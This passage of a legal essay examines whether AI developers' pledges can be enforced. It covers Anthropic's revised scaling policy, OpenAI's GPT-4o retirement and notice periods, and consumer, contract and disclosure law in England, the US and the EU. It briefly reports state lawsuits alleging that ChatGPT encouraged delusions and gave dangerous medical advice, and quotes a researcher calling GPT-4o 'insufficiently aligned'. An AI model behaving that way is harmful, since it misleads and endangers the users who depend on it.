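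Public bodies do most of the enforcement. Local trading standards authorities must enforce these rules in their areas, and the CMA may also enforce them. Under the new regime, the CMA and the courts can impose fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the regulator's summary of *what businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*. However, breaking a code of conduct is not a crime, because section 237 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* makes the other misleading actions offences but omits that one.

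Consumers' rights are narrower than the regulators' powers. Consumers must have contracted with the trader or paid it, and the misleading action must have been "a significant factor" in their decision to do so. The Act gives them no redress for a misleading omission, so only a public body could use the new regime against an unannounced revision. The new private remedies also needed further regulations before they could start, so they did not come into force with the rest of the regime in April 2025. In the meantime, consumers kept their remedies under the 2008 rules, according to SCL's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2025*.

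Each subscriber's loss would be small, so collective claims might matter more than any change to individual rights. In April 2026 the Law Commission was considering a class-action regime for consumers, according to *Consumer law* (2026), a regulatory bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### Promissory estoppel in England and the United States

People who relied on a pledge without a contract might turn to promissory estoppel. In England it would rarely help them, because it generally works only as a defence to a claim.

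The leading case is *Combe v Combe* (1951). A husband promised his wife £100 a year when they divorced, and she did not apply to a court for maintenance. He never paid. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim for the arrears because he had not asked her to give up anything in exchange for his promise. Estoppel, which lawyers call a shield and not a sword, could have given her a defence if he had sued her over a right he had promised not to enforce, but it could not support a claim of her own.

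If people could sue on a promise merely because they had relied on it, English law's requirement that they give something in return would mean little. The Court of Appeal rejected such a claim in *Baird Textile Holdings v Marks & Spencer* (2001), where a clothing supplier lost its main customer at short notice after about 30 years. Baird had organised its business around Marks & Spencer, but it had no long-term contract and could not use estoppel to create one. A software business that had assumed a model would remain available would face the same objection.

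English law allows people to sue on promises about land under a related doctrine, proprietary estoppel. Australia's High Court went further in *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988), allowing a claim for losses incurred in reliance on an expected lease, but English judges have not generally followed it. A user could still use promissory estoppel as a defence. If a developer promised not to enforce a usage restriction and then sued a customer for breaching it, the customer could rely on that promise, although the developer could usually restore the restriction for the future by giving reasonable notice.

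American law, unlike English law, allows this claim. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a promise can bind without a bargain if the promisor should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act, it did so, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement". The remedy "may be limited as justice requires", so a court might award a claimant what they spent in reliance on the promise but not order the promisor to keep it.

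The person who relied on the promise can sue, even if they are not a consumer. They must prove that the promise was definite, that the promisor should have foreseen their reliance, that they suffered a loss, and that leaving the promise unenforced would be unjust. An API customer that spent money adapting its product because a developer had promised to keep a model running until a stated date would have a plausible case. A researcher who turned down another job because of a safety pledge might also have one, but a casual user who had only been reassured would not.

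A revision clause makes reliance look less reasonable, because the promisor has said that the promise may change. But if a developer reserved the right to change its retirement policy and then told a particular customer that it would not use that right before June, the customer could still reasonably rely on the later, more specific promise.

### What American courts have done with platforms' promises

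Claims against social media companies have required courts to decide how specific a published promise must be. Many of these cases involve section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content.

In *Murphy v. Twitter*, the journalist Meghan Murphy sued Twitter for breach of contract, promissory estoppel and unfair competition after it banned her in 2018 for breaking its rule on hateful conduct. She argued that Twitter had changed the rule and applied it to earlier posts. A California appeal court rejected all three claims in 2021, holding that section 230 protected Twitter's editorial decisions and that she had no valid claim under state law anyway. The hateful conduct policy was already in place when she began posting the tweets, and Twitter had reserved the right to suspend accounts "for any or no reason", according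 to Justia's *Murphy v. Twitter, Inc*.

The court distinguished an earlier case, *Barnes v. Yahoo*, in which a woman's former boyfriend had posted nude pictures of her on a fake profile. A Yahoo director promised her by telephone to see to the profile's removal personally, but it stayed up. The woman could sue on that promise. *Planning to Sue Twitter Over an Account Suspension?* (Goldman, 2021) quotes the *Murphy* court, which called it a "specific personal promise". Nobody at Twitter had promised to leave Murphy's account alone, and the court contrasted the Yahoo promise with her complaint that Twitter had applied its general rules unfairly.

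A claim based on a promise to all users can also survive section 230 if the promise is specific enough. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app with ten million active users and no more than ten staff, told new users that it would reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages and ban people for inappropriate use. Carson Bride, a teenager who had received a stream of abusive messages through the app, searched for ways to identify the senders and killed himself in June 2020. The company gave no real answer to his mother's later messages. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Tech., Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit wrote that section 230 does not immunize companies "from breaking their promises". It let his family and three other teenagers pursue their misrepresentation claims because the plaintiffs sought to hold Yolo to its own promise, not to a publisher's duties.

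The appeal judges did not decide that the promise was enforceable. Yolo could still argue that it had not meant users to rely on its statements, or that it had been warning bullies rather than making a promise to their victims. It never made those arguments because it stopped defending the case, but the trial judge accepted much the same points anyway.

In March 2026 the judge refused to enter default judgment against Yolo, and in May he refused again and dismissed the case. *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his reasons from the orders. He found terms such as "inappropriate usage" too subjective to show when Yolo had to act. The app had addressed its warnings to bullies, as "you", so their targets could not treat the warnings as promises to themselves. He also doubted that anyone could justifiably have relied on them. Bloomberg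 Law's *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying* (2026) confirms the outcome. Goldman thinks the appeal judges should never have revived such a weak case. Nobody opposed the family in 2026, so the trial judge's reasoning was less thoroughly tested than usual.

General assurances are even harder to enforce. In *Doe v. Grindr Inc* (2025), a 15-year-old boy had joined a dating app for adults by giving a false age, and alleged that four men he met through it had raped him. He claimed, among other things, that Grindr had negligently misrepresented the app as "designed to create a safe and secure environment for its users". The Ninth Circuit treated this as a description of Grindr's moderation policy, which section 230 protected, and added that a promise of safety and security was "too general to be enforced".

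Section 230 should matter less to AI developers, because a pledge to delay training or keep a model available concerns the company's own conduct, and honoring it would not require moderating other people's posts. The rulings on specificity matter more. Under them, a promise of 60 days' notice before retiring a model is reasonably clear, but a general statement that a company develops AI safely is not. The pause pledge is harder to classify because its 2023 version set numerical testing intervals and a procedure for stopping, but also depended on judgments about danger that a court might find as difficult to apply as "inappropriate usage".

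### Regulators in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without finding a customer who relied on a promise. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a deception case, the FTC must show a statement, omission or practice that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a matter likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Private individuals cannot sue under section 5, but most states have similar laws, many of which allow private claims.

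A revision clause protects a company less here, at least when the company changes the rules for data it already holds. In February 2024 FTC staff published a warning to AI companies, *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. They were concerned that companies wanting training data might loosen their privacy promises and disclose the change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms.

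FTC staff cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers, and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair, and Gateway settled. Settlements and staff warnings are weaker authority than a judgment, but the FTC has held this position for two decades.

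Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms, which let existing users refuse and did not automatically cover old conversations, looks like an attempt to stay within that limit. The FTC's reasoning is harder to apply to a safety pledge. A company that loosens a privacy promise still has the data people gave it because of that promise. Customers may have paid a company money they would have spent elsewhere because of its safety pledge, but most can stop paying if the pledge is loosened.

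The FTC has since examined AI developers' conduct more broadly. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for material that reportedly included records of safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena demands evidence but does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. The inquiries show that the FTC thinks consumer protection law may cover safety, but they have not established that revising a safety framework breaks that law.

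Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press reported that the complaints describe the chatbot encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states. These suits concern what OpenAI said about a product people were already using. The states do not need to show that it abandoned a promise about the future, so winning would do little to settle whether a company is liable for abandoning one.

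California also allows some private suits over companies' statements about themselves. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so an activist could sue the company for false advertising. The case settled before trial. Since voters changed the law in 2004, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the statement. A subscriber who paid for a model because of a false account of its maker's safety practices might meet that requirement, but someone who never bought anything would not.

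### Statutes on safety frameworks

Legislatures have begun to regulate the frameworks directly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

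| Law | What a developer must do when it changes its framework | Penalty for non-compliance | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Up to $1 million per violation, including failure to follow its own framework | The state's Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The state's Attorney General |
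| EU code of practice, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Record how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days | For breach of the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

Unlike private law, SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable on behalf of everyone, including people who have never been customers. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone read the framework. The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

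But the developer decides what level of safety its framework promises. The law lists only the topics that the framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators and the security of model weights. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the California law, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one that the state does not enforce, although the ban on misleading statements about risk could still apply to both.

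Users cannot sue for the penalty under SB 53, because a civil action to recover it may be "brought only by the Attorney General". The largest penalty for a single violation is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. In Europe, a business that builds its own AI system on a developer's model may complain to the AI Office, but the Commission decides what to do about the complaint. Under the code of practice, signatories send the AI Office their full framework but need to give the public only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

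There has been little enforcement so far. The European Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and New York's law has yet to take effect. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that its wording had been ambiguous. California does not appear to have brought a public case over the release. The dispute suggests that even a framework with legal force may be hard to enforce if the company drafted it loosely.

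### A truthful pledge, openly withdrawn

Contract, consumer law and disclosure statutes work best against a company that lies, hides a change or breaks a rule still in force. They work less well against a developer that meant its pledge when it made it, followed it while it was in force, and then withdrew it with a public explanation.

In English law, a statement about the future can be a misrepresentation if the speaker did not mean it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors borrowed money from the public by saying they would use it to expand the business, when they mainly wanted to pay off debts. Bowen LJ held that a person's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", so lying about one's intentions is lying about a fact. A company that meant its pledge when it made it, and later changed course, has not lied about its intentions. The FTC would also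 struggle to call the original pledge deceptive, unless the company had left people with the false impression that the pledge could not change.

That exception could matter to Anthropic, given how firmly its employees had described the pause rule. If the company kept using the rule to sell its products after deciding to abandon it, a regulator might have a case about that period, though it would be difficult to prove when the company had decided.

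Disclosure laws would not hold a developer to a pledge it openly revises. Anthropic published its February 2026 policy together with its reasons, which is roughly what California's SB 53 requires of a company that changes its official framework. The state's Attorney General can act if a developer gives no justification, or a misleading one, but the law does not authorise the Attorney General to restore the old pledge if the justification is honest but unconvincing.

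Miss Coughlan's claim would have failed under most of these rules too. Nobody found that the health authority lied when it promised her a home for life, and it did not hide its decision to close Mardon House. She won because the court could judge whether the authority's reason justified breaking its promise. A user whose developer has openly withdrawn a sincere pledge can sometimes get a refund or an explanation, but no regulator or court has a general power to judge whether the developer's reason justified the withdrawal.

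## The case for protecting how commitments are changed

In *Bhatt Murphy*, the 2008 case about compensation for miscarriages of justice, Sedley LJ agreed that the claimants should lose but described a limited protection for a person who relies on a policy. Although that person cannot expect the policy to stay the same, he can expect officials to apply it fairly while it lasts and not to change it in a way that "unfairly frustrates any reliance he has legitimately placed on it" (quoted in Drummond's note for the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn).

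The same idea suggests a middle position for AI developers. A developer could revise its commitments, but it would owe users notice, reasons, a transition and sometimes compensation.

Moffett explains that Sedley LJ was concerned with how a public body makes a change, not with the change itself. A court would ask whether the body gave notice, phased the change in or made exceptions. Moffett adds that a body that has made some of these arrangements will be hard to challenge. The three claimants in *Bhatt Murphy* lost even though the exception for applications already received did not help them. Sedley LJ's remarks were not necessary to the decision, and the Master of the Rolls, who also heard the case, declined to say whether he agreed with them.

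Moffett's discussion also supports the middle position, because a public body usually finds it harder to justify refusing people a fair hearing than refusing them a benefit. Similarly, a developer may have good reasons for retiring a model but will seldom have a good reason not to tell customers when it will do so.

### Notice

A duty of notice would require a developer to tell affected users directly, and early enough for them to respond. On its *Deprecations* page for software developers, OpenAI promises to email customers who are using a model and to give at least six months' notice before retiring most generally available models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers only 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o, whereas it told API customers on 18 November 2025 that it would withdraw the corresponding API version on 17 February 2026, three months later.

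When the duty to warn begins also matters. Brown discusses an ombudsman's decision about Trafford Council, which did not normally let people use its care payments to employ a relative living in the same household. A woman asked if she could employ her son, got no clear answer, and hired him. The council knew by mid-2012 but did nothing until mid-2013, when it gave her four weeks' notice that it would stop the payments. The ombudsman found that the council's year of silence had given mother and son a legitimate expectation.

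By that standard, a developer should warn users once it knows that a change is coming. The #keep4o movement, which campaigns to save GPT-4o, alleges in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that an OpenAI spokesperson said in November 2025 that there was no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT. If the spokesperson was right, OpenAI had nothing to warn subscribers about at the time, but if the company had already decided to retire the model, it should have told them before they renewed.

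Notice works best for commitments about model availability and data, because users can move their software, save their conversations or opt out. It has some value for safety pledges too, since employees, researchers and governments can object before a change takes effect. Anthropic's current amendment clause allows the company to publish a change on the day it takes effect, which leaves them no time to object. Notice does little for people who have no alternative and no influence over the decision.

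### Reasons

According to Moffett, a public body that departs from a legitimate expectation must usually take the expectation into account and give reasons for its decision. A developer with the same duty would have to identify each important change, explain it, and say how it had considered the people who relied on the old text. The disclosure statutes already require a justification for some changes, but a developer can justify a change without mentioning those people.

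This protection suits safety frameworks best. Most of their readers have no contract with the developer and have lost no money, but they use the frameworks to judge how much risk the company is taking. Zhu found that readers could not have identified most of the important changes from developers' own accounts, so even this modest duty would change what developers do.

However, a company can clearly explain a bad decision. The Home Office explained why it changed its mind about HI and still lost the case. Users would have no tribunal to assess a developer's reasons, so they would have to rely on public criticism.

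### Transition

A transitional arrangement lets people who have acted on an old rule finish under it. In *Patel*, a former pharmacist asked the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors, about its rules on overseas medical degrees. The GMC assured him it would accept the degree he planned to take, mainly by distance learning, at a Caribbean university. It then tightened its rules because some medical schools had claimed false affiliations with recognised institutions.

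The Court of Appeal held that the new rules were lawful but that Patel could rely on the specific assurance he had received (UK Human Rights Blog, *Doctor entitled to rely on GMC's assurance*, 2013). In these circumstances, the GMC could not change its policy without some transitional provision (law firm Fieldfisher's summary, *R Patel v General Medical Council 2013 EWCA Civ 327*). The court ordered the GMC to recognise his degree (Dyer, *GMC criticised for not making transitional arrangements when changing rules*, 2013).

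OpenAI made a transition of this kind when it began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. Active customers can create fine-tuned models until January 2027 and can keep using them until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

Safety pledges are harder to phase out in this way. A developer cannot keep a pause rule for people who relied on it and drop it for everyone else, because it either trains the model or does not. It could, however, keep applying the old rule to models already in training. Anthropic did something comparable in February 2026 when it kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. But a transition only delays the loss for someone who wanted the commitment to last.

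### Compensation

Brown would let public bodies break some promises in the public interest, but would make them pay for the losses they cause. *The real price of legitimate expectations* (Oxford University Press, 2018) uses the difficult example of John Downey, a suspect in the 1982 Hyde Park bombing. The police in Northern Ireland wrote to him that they knew of no British force looking for him. In fact, the Metropolitan Police wanted him over the bombing, and in 2013 they arrested him at Gatwick airport on his way to a holiday. His trial collapsed the following year because the letter had misled him. Brown thinks the trial should have gone ahead, and that Downey should have been able to claim the cost of the holiday.

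This compensation covers what a person lost by relying on the promise, not the value of what the body promised. Brown (2011), in *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations*, considers three grounds for it:

- **Security.** Utilitarian writers such as Jeremy Bentham thought people suffer when the law upsets expectations around which they have planned their lives.
- **Credible commitments.** People have more reason to believe a policymaker who will have to pay for going back on a promise.
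- **Fairness.** Brown draws on John Rawls's theory of justice to argue that the rule of law should secure fairness for each individual, as well as increase total welfare. Brown finds this the most robust ground.

The argument from credible commitments transfers most easily to developers. A company that wants governments and customers to believe its pledges can agree to pay if it breaks them. The payments would have to be large enough to affect its decisions, or it would treat them as a cost of doing business.

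English courts rarely award money in these cases. Judicial review does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, as Brasted and Marlow explain in *Light relief?*, so a claimant needs a separate legal ground, such as a breach of the Human Rights Act. The traditional justification is that judges supervise public bodies for the benefit of the public, not just the person who brings the claim. EU law is more generous to people who lose money through an institution's unlawful act, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public law is out of step and off the pace*. Malloch (2014), in *Closing the gap*, considers the English rule arbitrary and unfair, and the Law Commission has called for its reform.

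Judges therefore usually choose between ordering the body to reconsider and ordering it to keep its promise. In *Bibi*, the trial judge had declared that Newham council's duty to the two families would continue until it gave them secure tenancies. The Court of Appeal instead sent the matter back to the council in *London Borough of Newham & Ors, R v* (2001). Moffett reads the case as allowing a court to compel performance only when the body could lawfully reach just one decision. Giving these families secure homes would have made others wait longer, whereas recognising Patel's degree took nothing from other doctors.

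These reasons for avoiding damages have less force against a developer. Courts routinely award damages against companies in private law, and enforcing a company's promise to a customer does not involve supervising government for the public. An order to reconsider would achieve less against a developer than against a council, because a developer with no duty to weigh users' interests could make the same decision again.

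Compensation suits promises that specify a date or a price. A developer that retired a model early could refund subscribers and pay API customers for hurried changes to their software. But people who face greater risk because a developer weakened its safety policy have no expenses to claim, and money would be a poor substitute for the protection they lost.

### Remedies when a developer retires a model

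After OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, the #keep4o movement demanded restored access in ChatGPT, the release of the model's text-only weights and a public apology. The two practical remedies, access and weights, would return quite different things to users.

| Remedy | What users would get back | What it would cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Longer access in the app | The same model in the same setting | The developer must keep running and maintaining an old model, including any faults it has |
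| Access through the API only | The model without the app's features, and perhaps in a different version | Users need suitable software and must pay for what they use, and the developer can still end access later |
| Preserved weights | Nothing at first, though the developer could bring the model back | The developer must store the weights and protect them from theft |
| Published weights | A copy that the developer cannot withdraw | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights |

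Longer access would help subscribers most directly. According to the campaign, OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o. The campaign objects that OpenAI counted about 800 million people, most of whom had no access to the model. Even 0.1 per cent of that total is about 800,000 people, enough to make a few more months of access worth considering. The main argument against longer access is that the model may do harm. The campaign's own press release quotes an OpenAI researcher who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned".

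API access would have given subscribers less than it appears to. OpenAI kept the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o in the API until 23 October 2026, eight months after removing the model from ChatGPT. But it withdrew the API version that tracked ChatGPT's only four days after that removal, so someone attached to the way the model talked in the app would have had to use a different version. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date, which could help a business but is not realistic for most individual subscribers.

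Preserving the weights, as Anthropic has promised to do, is a sensible minimum because a developer that deletes them can never restore the model. Publishing them is also irreversible. The campaign argues that a model thousands of people depend on is a public utility, and that OpenAI should hand it over if it no longer wants to run it. But publication would expose people who never used the model to whatever others did with it, and the company would lose control of a valuable asset. A disappointed subscriber has a much stronger claim to a longer transition than to a public release.

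### Losses that notice cannot prevent

People who want developers held to their commitments can object that a fair process does little for someone who loses something they cannot replace. A year's warning would not have given Miss Coughlan another home for life. The #keep4o movement makes a similar complaint about GPT-4o. It surveyed 604 people and reported that GPT-5.2 met none of the needs of those who had used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. Campaigners ran the survey, so it cannot show how common such losses are, but some people clearly felt they had no substitute.

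The objection is also strong for safety pledges. If a developer gives the public six months' notice that it will drop a pause rule, most people can use that time only to protest.

Defenders of the middle position can partly answer this by setting stricter requirements for a transition. An adequate substitute might have released the health authority in *Coughlan* from its promise, and a developer could likewise have to offer the nearest available equivalent of what it withdrew, such as continued access to a similar model, or a safeguard of comparable strength in place of a pause. Where no substitute exists, the objection succeeds, and only keeping the promise would protect the people who relied on it.

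### Changes that cannot wait

Developers worry that a duty of notice could stop them from acting quickly. If a company discovers that its model gives useful help with biological weapons, it should not leave the model available for six months while customers prepare. Announcing the problem in advance could also encourage people to exploit it.

Courts have accepted similar arguments from public bodies. In the *GCHQ* case, the House of Lords allowed the government to ban trade unions at its intelligence centre without consulting staff, because national security was at stake. Moffett cites other cases in which judges excused a failure to consult because there was no time, or said they would have excused it because consultation might have defeated the purpose of the decision. OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods where safety or legal compliance requires faster action, but still promises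 as much notice as is reasonably possible.

Such an exception is easy to abuse. In *GCHQ*, Lord Fraser left the judgment about national security to the government because it alone had the necessary information, and a developer could make the same claim about its models. Outsiders would need a way to check the claim afterwards.

But a developer could seldom use the exception to weaken a safety pledge, because a month's delay would keep the stricter rule in force for another month. Urgency also excuses the developer only from duties that would slow it down. A company that withdraws a dangerous model overnight can still publish its reasons the following week and refund the customers who paid for it.

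## Whether the commitments meet the doctrine's conditions

A developer has to justify changing a commitment only if someone was entitled to expect the developer to keep it. Suppose a court could review OpenAI and Anthropic as if they were government departments. A user would have to prove that the company made a clear promise, with authority and without a relevant qualification, and that the promise covered that user. The user would probably not have to prove that they relied on the promise, but reliance would make breaking it look more unfair.

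Four of the companies' commitments would do very differently under these conditions.

| Commitment | Clear? | Authorised? | Unqualified? | Addressed to an identifiable group? | Relied on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Mostly, though the final step depends on a judgement about danger | Yes | No: Anthropic could amend it, and foresaw an emergency exception | No, apart from its distribution partners | By some staff, but there is no good evidence about users |
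| Sam Altman's assurance about GPT-4o | Yes on giving notice, vague on how much | Probably | Yes, on its face | Yes: ChatGPT's paying users | Possibly, by people who kept paying because of it |
| OpenAI's API notice periods | Yes | Yes | Nearly: the exception covers safety and compliance | Yes: customers using the model | Very likely |
| OpenAI's former ban on military uses | Clear as a rule, but not a promise to keep the rule | Yes | OpenAI gave no undertaking that it would last | No | No good evidence about users |

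OpenAI's ban on military uses is the easiest case because it was part of a usage policy, which restricted customers without promising them anything. Like the claimants in *Bhatt Murphy*, people who supported the ban knew the policy but had no undertaking that it would continue.

A developer can turn a usage rule into a promise by committing to keep it. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to "maintain and enforce" an acceptable use policy that restricted, at a minimum, catastrophic and high-harm uses. Based on that wording, a customer could expect Anthropic to keep restricting those uses, but not to keep any stricter rule it had at the time.

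### The farmers who expected a consultation

A recent tax case shows how a qualification can weaken a claim to a legitimate expectation. In October 2024 the Chancellor of the Exchequer announced a cap on two inheritance tax reliefs for farms and businesses, which until then had covered the full value of the property. The government consulted only on how the cap would apply to property in trusts. In *George Martin & Ors v The Chancellor of the Exchequer & Anor* (2026), two farmers and an association of farmers and businesses argued in the High Court that the government had promised to consult on the cap itself.

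They relied on three government papers from 2010, 2011 and 2017. The 2011 paper helped them most, because in it the government undertook to hold at least one "formal, written, public consultation" on any significant reform. But the government introduced its list of undertakings with the words "where possible". It also said that it would generally not consult on straightforward changes to rates, allowances and thresholds, and that it would sometimes need to deviate from the framework altogether.

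On 12 May 2026 Lady Justice Whipple, with the other judge's agreement, refused permission for the claim. She held that it was for the government to decide when consultation was possible. She also held that the government had never said how broad a consultation would be, so its narrow consultation on trusts satisfied the sentence the farmers relied on. She called the commitments "essentially political", made by politicians about how they intended to govern and enforceable "in the political arena". The claim also failed because the farmers brought it too late and it intruded on Parliament's control of taxation, but neither point affects how a court interprets a promise.

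The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that policy documents of this kind are unlikely to support a claim unless they contain clear and specific commitments, even if people have widely accepted and relied on the documents.

Much of what developers publish would fail for the same reason. In 2026 Anthropic described the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and a court would accept that description. Even in 2023, the company promised to publish its test results only "where possible", and the farmers' claim failed because of the same wording.

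The pause pledge had no such hedge. Elsewhere in the 2023 policy, Anthropic said that its internal forecasts of model capabilities were "not hard commitments", which implies that it considered other parts of the policy to be hard commitments. It expected its security and release requirements for the next level of models to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote about measuring risk, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the pledge contained no unwritten exception for competition.

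Anthropic could still borrow Lady Justice Whipple's phrase and say that its pledges stated how its managers intended to run the company, and that critics, staff and customers could enforce them through public pressure. But she used the phrase after finding that the government's wording was too qualified to be binding. She left open whether a court could enforce a clear promise to consult on a change in tax policy.

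### What a power to amend takes away

Anthropic's better argument is that it had reserved the right to amend the policy. It wrote in 2023 that it would update the document periodically, and that its testing procedure "can and likely will be amended over time". If reserving that right defeated every promise in the document, hardly any policy could create an expectation, because organisations can change nearly all their policies. The effect of the reservation depends on what a person claims to have expected.

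Nobody could reasonably have expected the policy to stay the same forever. The amendment clause rules out that expectation, and *Bhatt Murphy* would have ruled it out even without the clause.

It was reasonable, however, to expect Anthropic to follow the policy while it remained in force. The Treasury's hedges allowed it to skip a consultation without changing its framework, whereas Anthropic's clause required the company to amend the policy before departing from it. If Anthropic had trained a model past the danger threshold in 2024 without pausing or amending the policy, the clause would have been no defence. The farmers similarly argued that the government had unlawfully failed to follow its own policy, but they lost because the government had never adopted the policy they described. Anthropic did breach a rule then in force when it finished tests three days late in 2024, though nobody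 seems to have lost anything as a result.

An expectation that a company will follow its own rules gives users limited protection, mainly against secret or careless departures from them. If a company can publish a change on the day it takes effect, as Anthropic now can, it can easily change a rule instead of breaking it.

People could also expect Anthropic to follow the process it had promised for making changes. The amendment clause contains promises about board approval, consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and publication. Because these promises are about procedure, a court could enforce them without telling the company what its safety policy should be.

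The 2023 clause went further, because it mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. But it said only that Anthropic "could envisage" such a step, which is the language of prediction, and Anthropic had already replaced the clause before the February 2026 rewrite, which a critic might call a substantial loosening without an emergency. Someone who had relied on the 2023 text would have to argue that if a single amendment could not have removed a protection, a series of smaller ones could not either, even though the clause then in force permitted each of them. That argument has some moral force, but a court would probably expect people who rely on an openly revised policy to read the revisions.

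Readers' best claim against Anthropic concerns the change log. Version 3.0 states that when Anthropic updates the policy, it "will record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". This commitment is unqualified, and anyone can check whether Anthropic has kept it. Anthropic arguably failed to do so with version 3.0 itself, which it described only as a comprehensive rewrite. A successful claimant would win a proper list of changes, which is much less than a pause but would be useful to people who rely on the policy.

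OpenAI's notice periods for API customers have a narrower exception, for safety and compliance. Like the security checks in HI's case, this exception limits the reasons the company can give for not providing the promised notice. OpenAI could not use it to retire a model early because the model had become expensive to run.

If OpenAI openly shortened its six-month minimum to one month, a customer who started using a model afterwards could not complain. A customer who had already built a product on the model under the six-month minimum would have a reasonable argument for keeping the longer period, much as Patel kept the benefit of what the General Medical Council had told him. But Patel had a personal assurance, so a customer who had only read the published page would have a weaker case.

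### "No plans" and "plenty of notice"

Campaigners for GPT-4o often treat two of Sam Altman's statements as one. According to a case file that the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent to OpenAI, Altman said on camera in late October 2025, "We have no plans to sunset 4o", and promised plenty of notice if that changed. He had also promised notice in a post on X that August.

The chief executive's statement that OpenAI had "no plans" to retire GPT-4o describes the company's intentions on the day he made it. If nobody had decided to retire the model by then, a decision three months later does not make the statement false. It may reassure people, but it is not a statement of what the company will do. A claimant could challenge it only by proving that OpenAI already had a plan. About three weeks after the date the campaigners give, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw the API version of GPT-4o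 that tracked the one in ChatGPT. This gives fair reason to suspect, but does not prove, that the company was also considering the model's future in the app.

In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to release an updated GPT-4o in its API as a dated version, a fixed copy that developers can keep using. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had still not done so by the time of the study, and that the newest fixed copy dated from November 2024. Developers who waited for the new version had reason to be annoyed, but OpenAI had said only that it planned to release one.

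"We will give plenty of notice" is a promise, because it commits the company to do something if it retires the model. It is also procedural, so OpenAI could have kept it and still retired GPT-4o. It is harder to say how much notice "plenty" requires. Under *Paponette*, which the High Court applied to the farmers, courts ask how the people who received a promise would reasonably have understood it on a fair reading. Altman was addressing subscribers who had just lost the model without warning. They would have understood "plenty" to mean at least enough time to prepare. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some of them had said in August that they "needed more time to transition key use cases".

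OpenAI retired GPT-4o 15 days after that announcement. It now promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, including chat versions. Those minimums would have given ChatGPT's paying subscribers 181 or 90 days. The notice they received was one day longer than the "2 weeks" OpenAI gives as an example for preview models, the only models for which it allows such short notice. It advises businesses not to use preview models for critical work unless they can move quickly.

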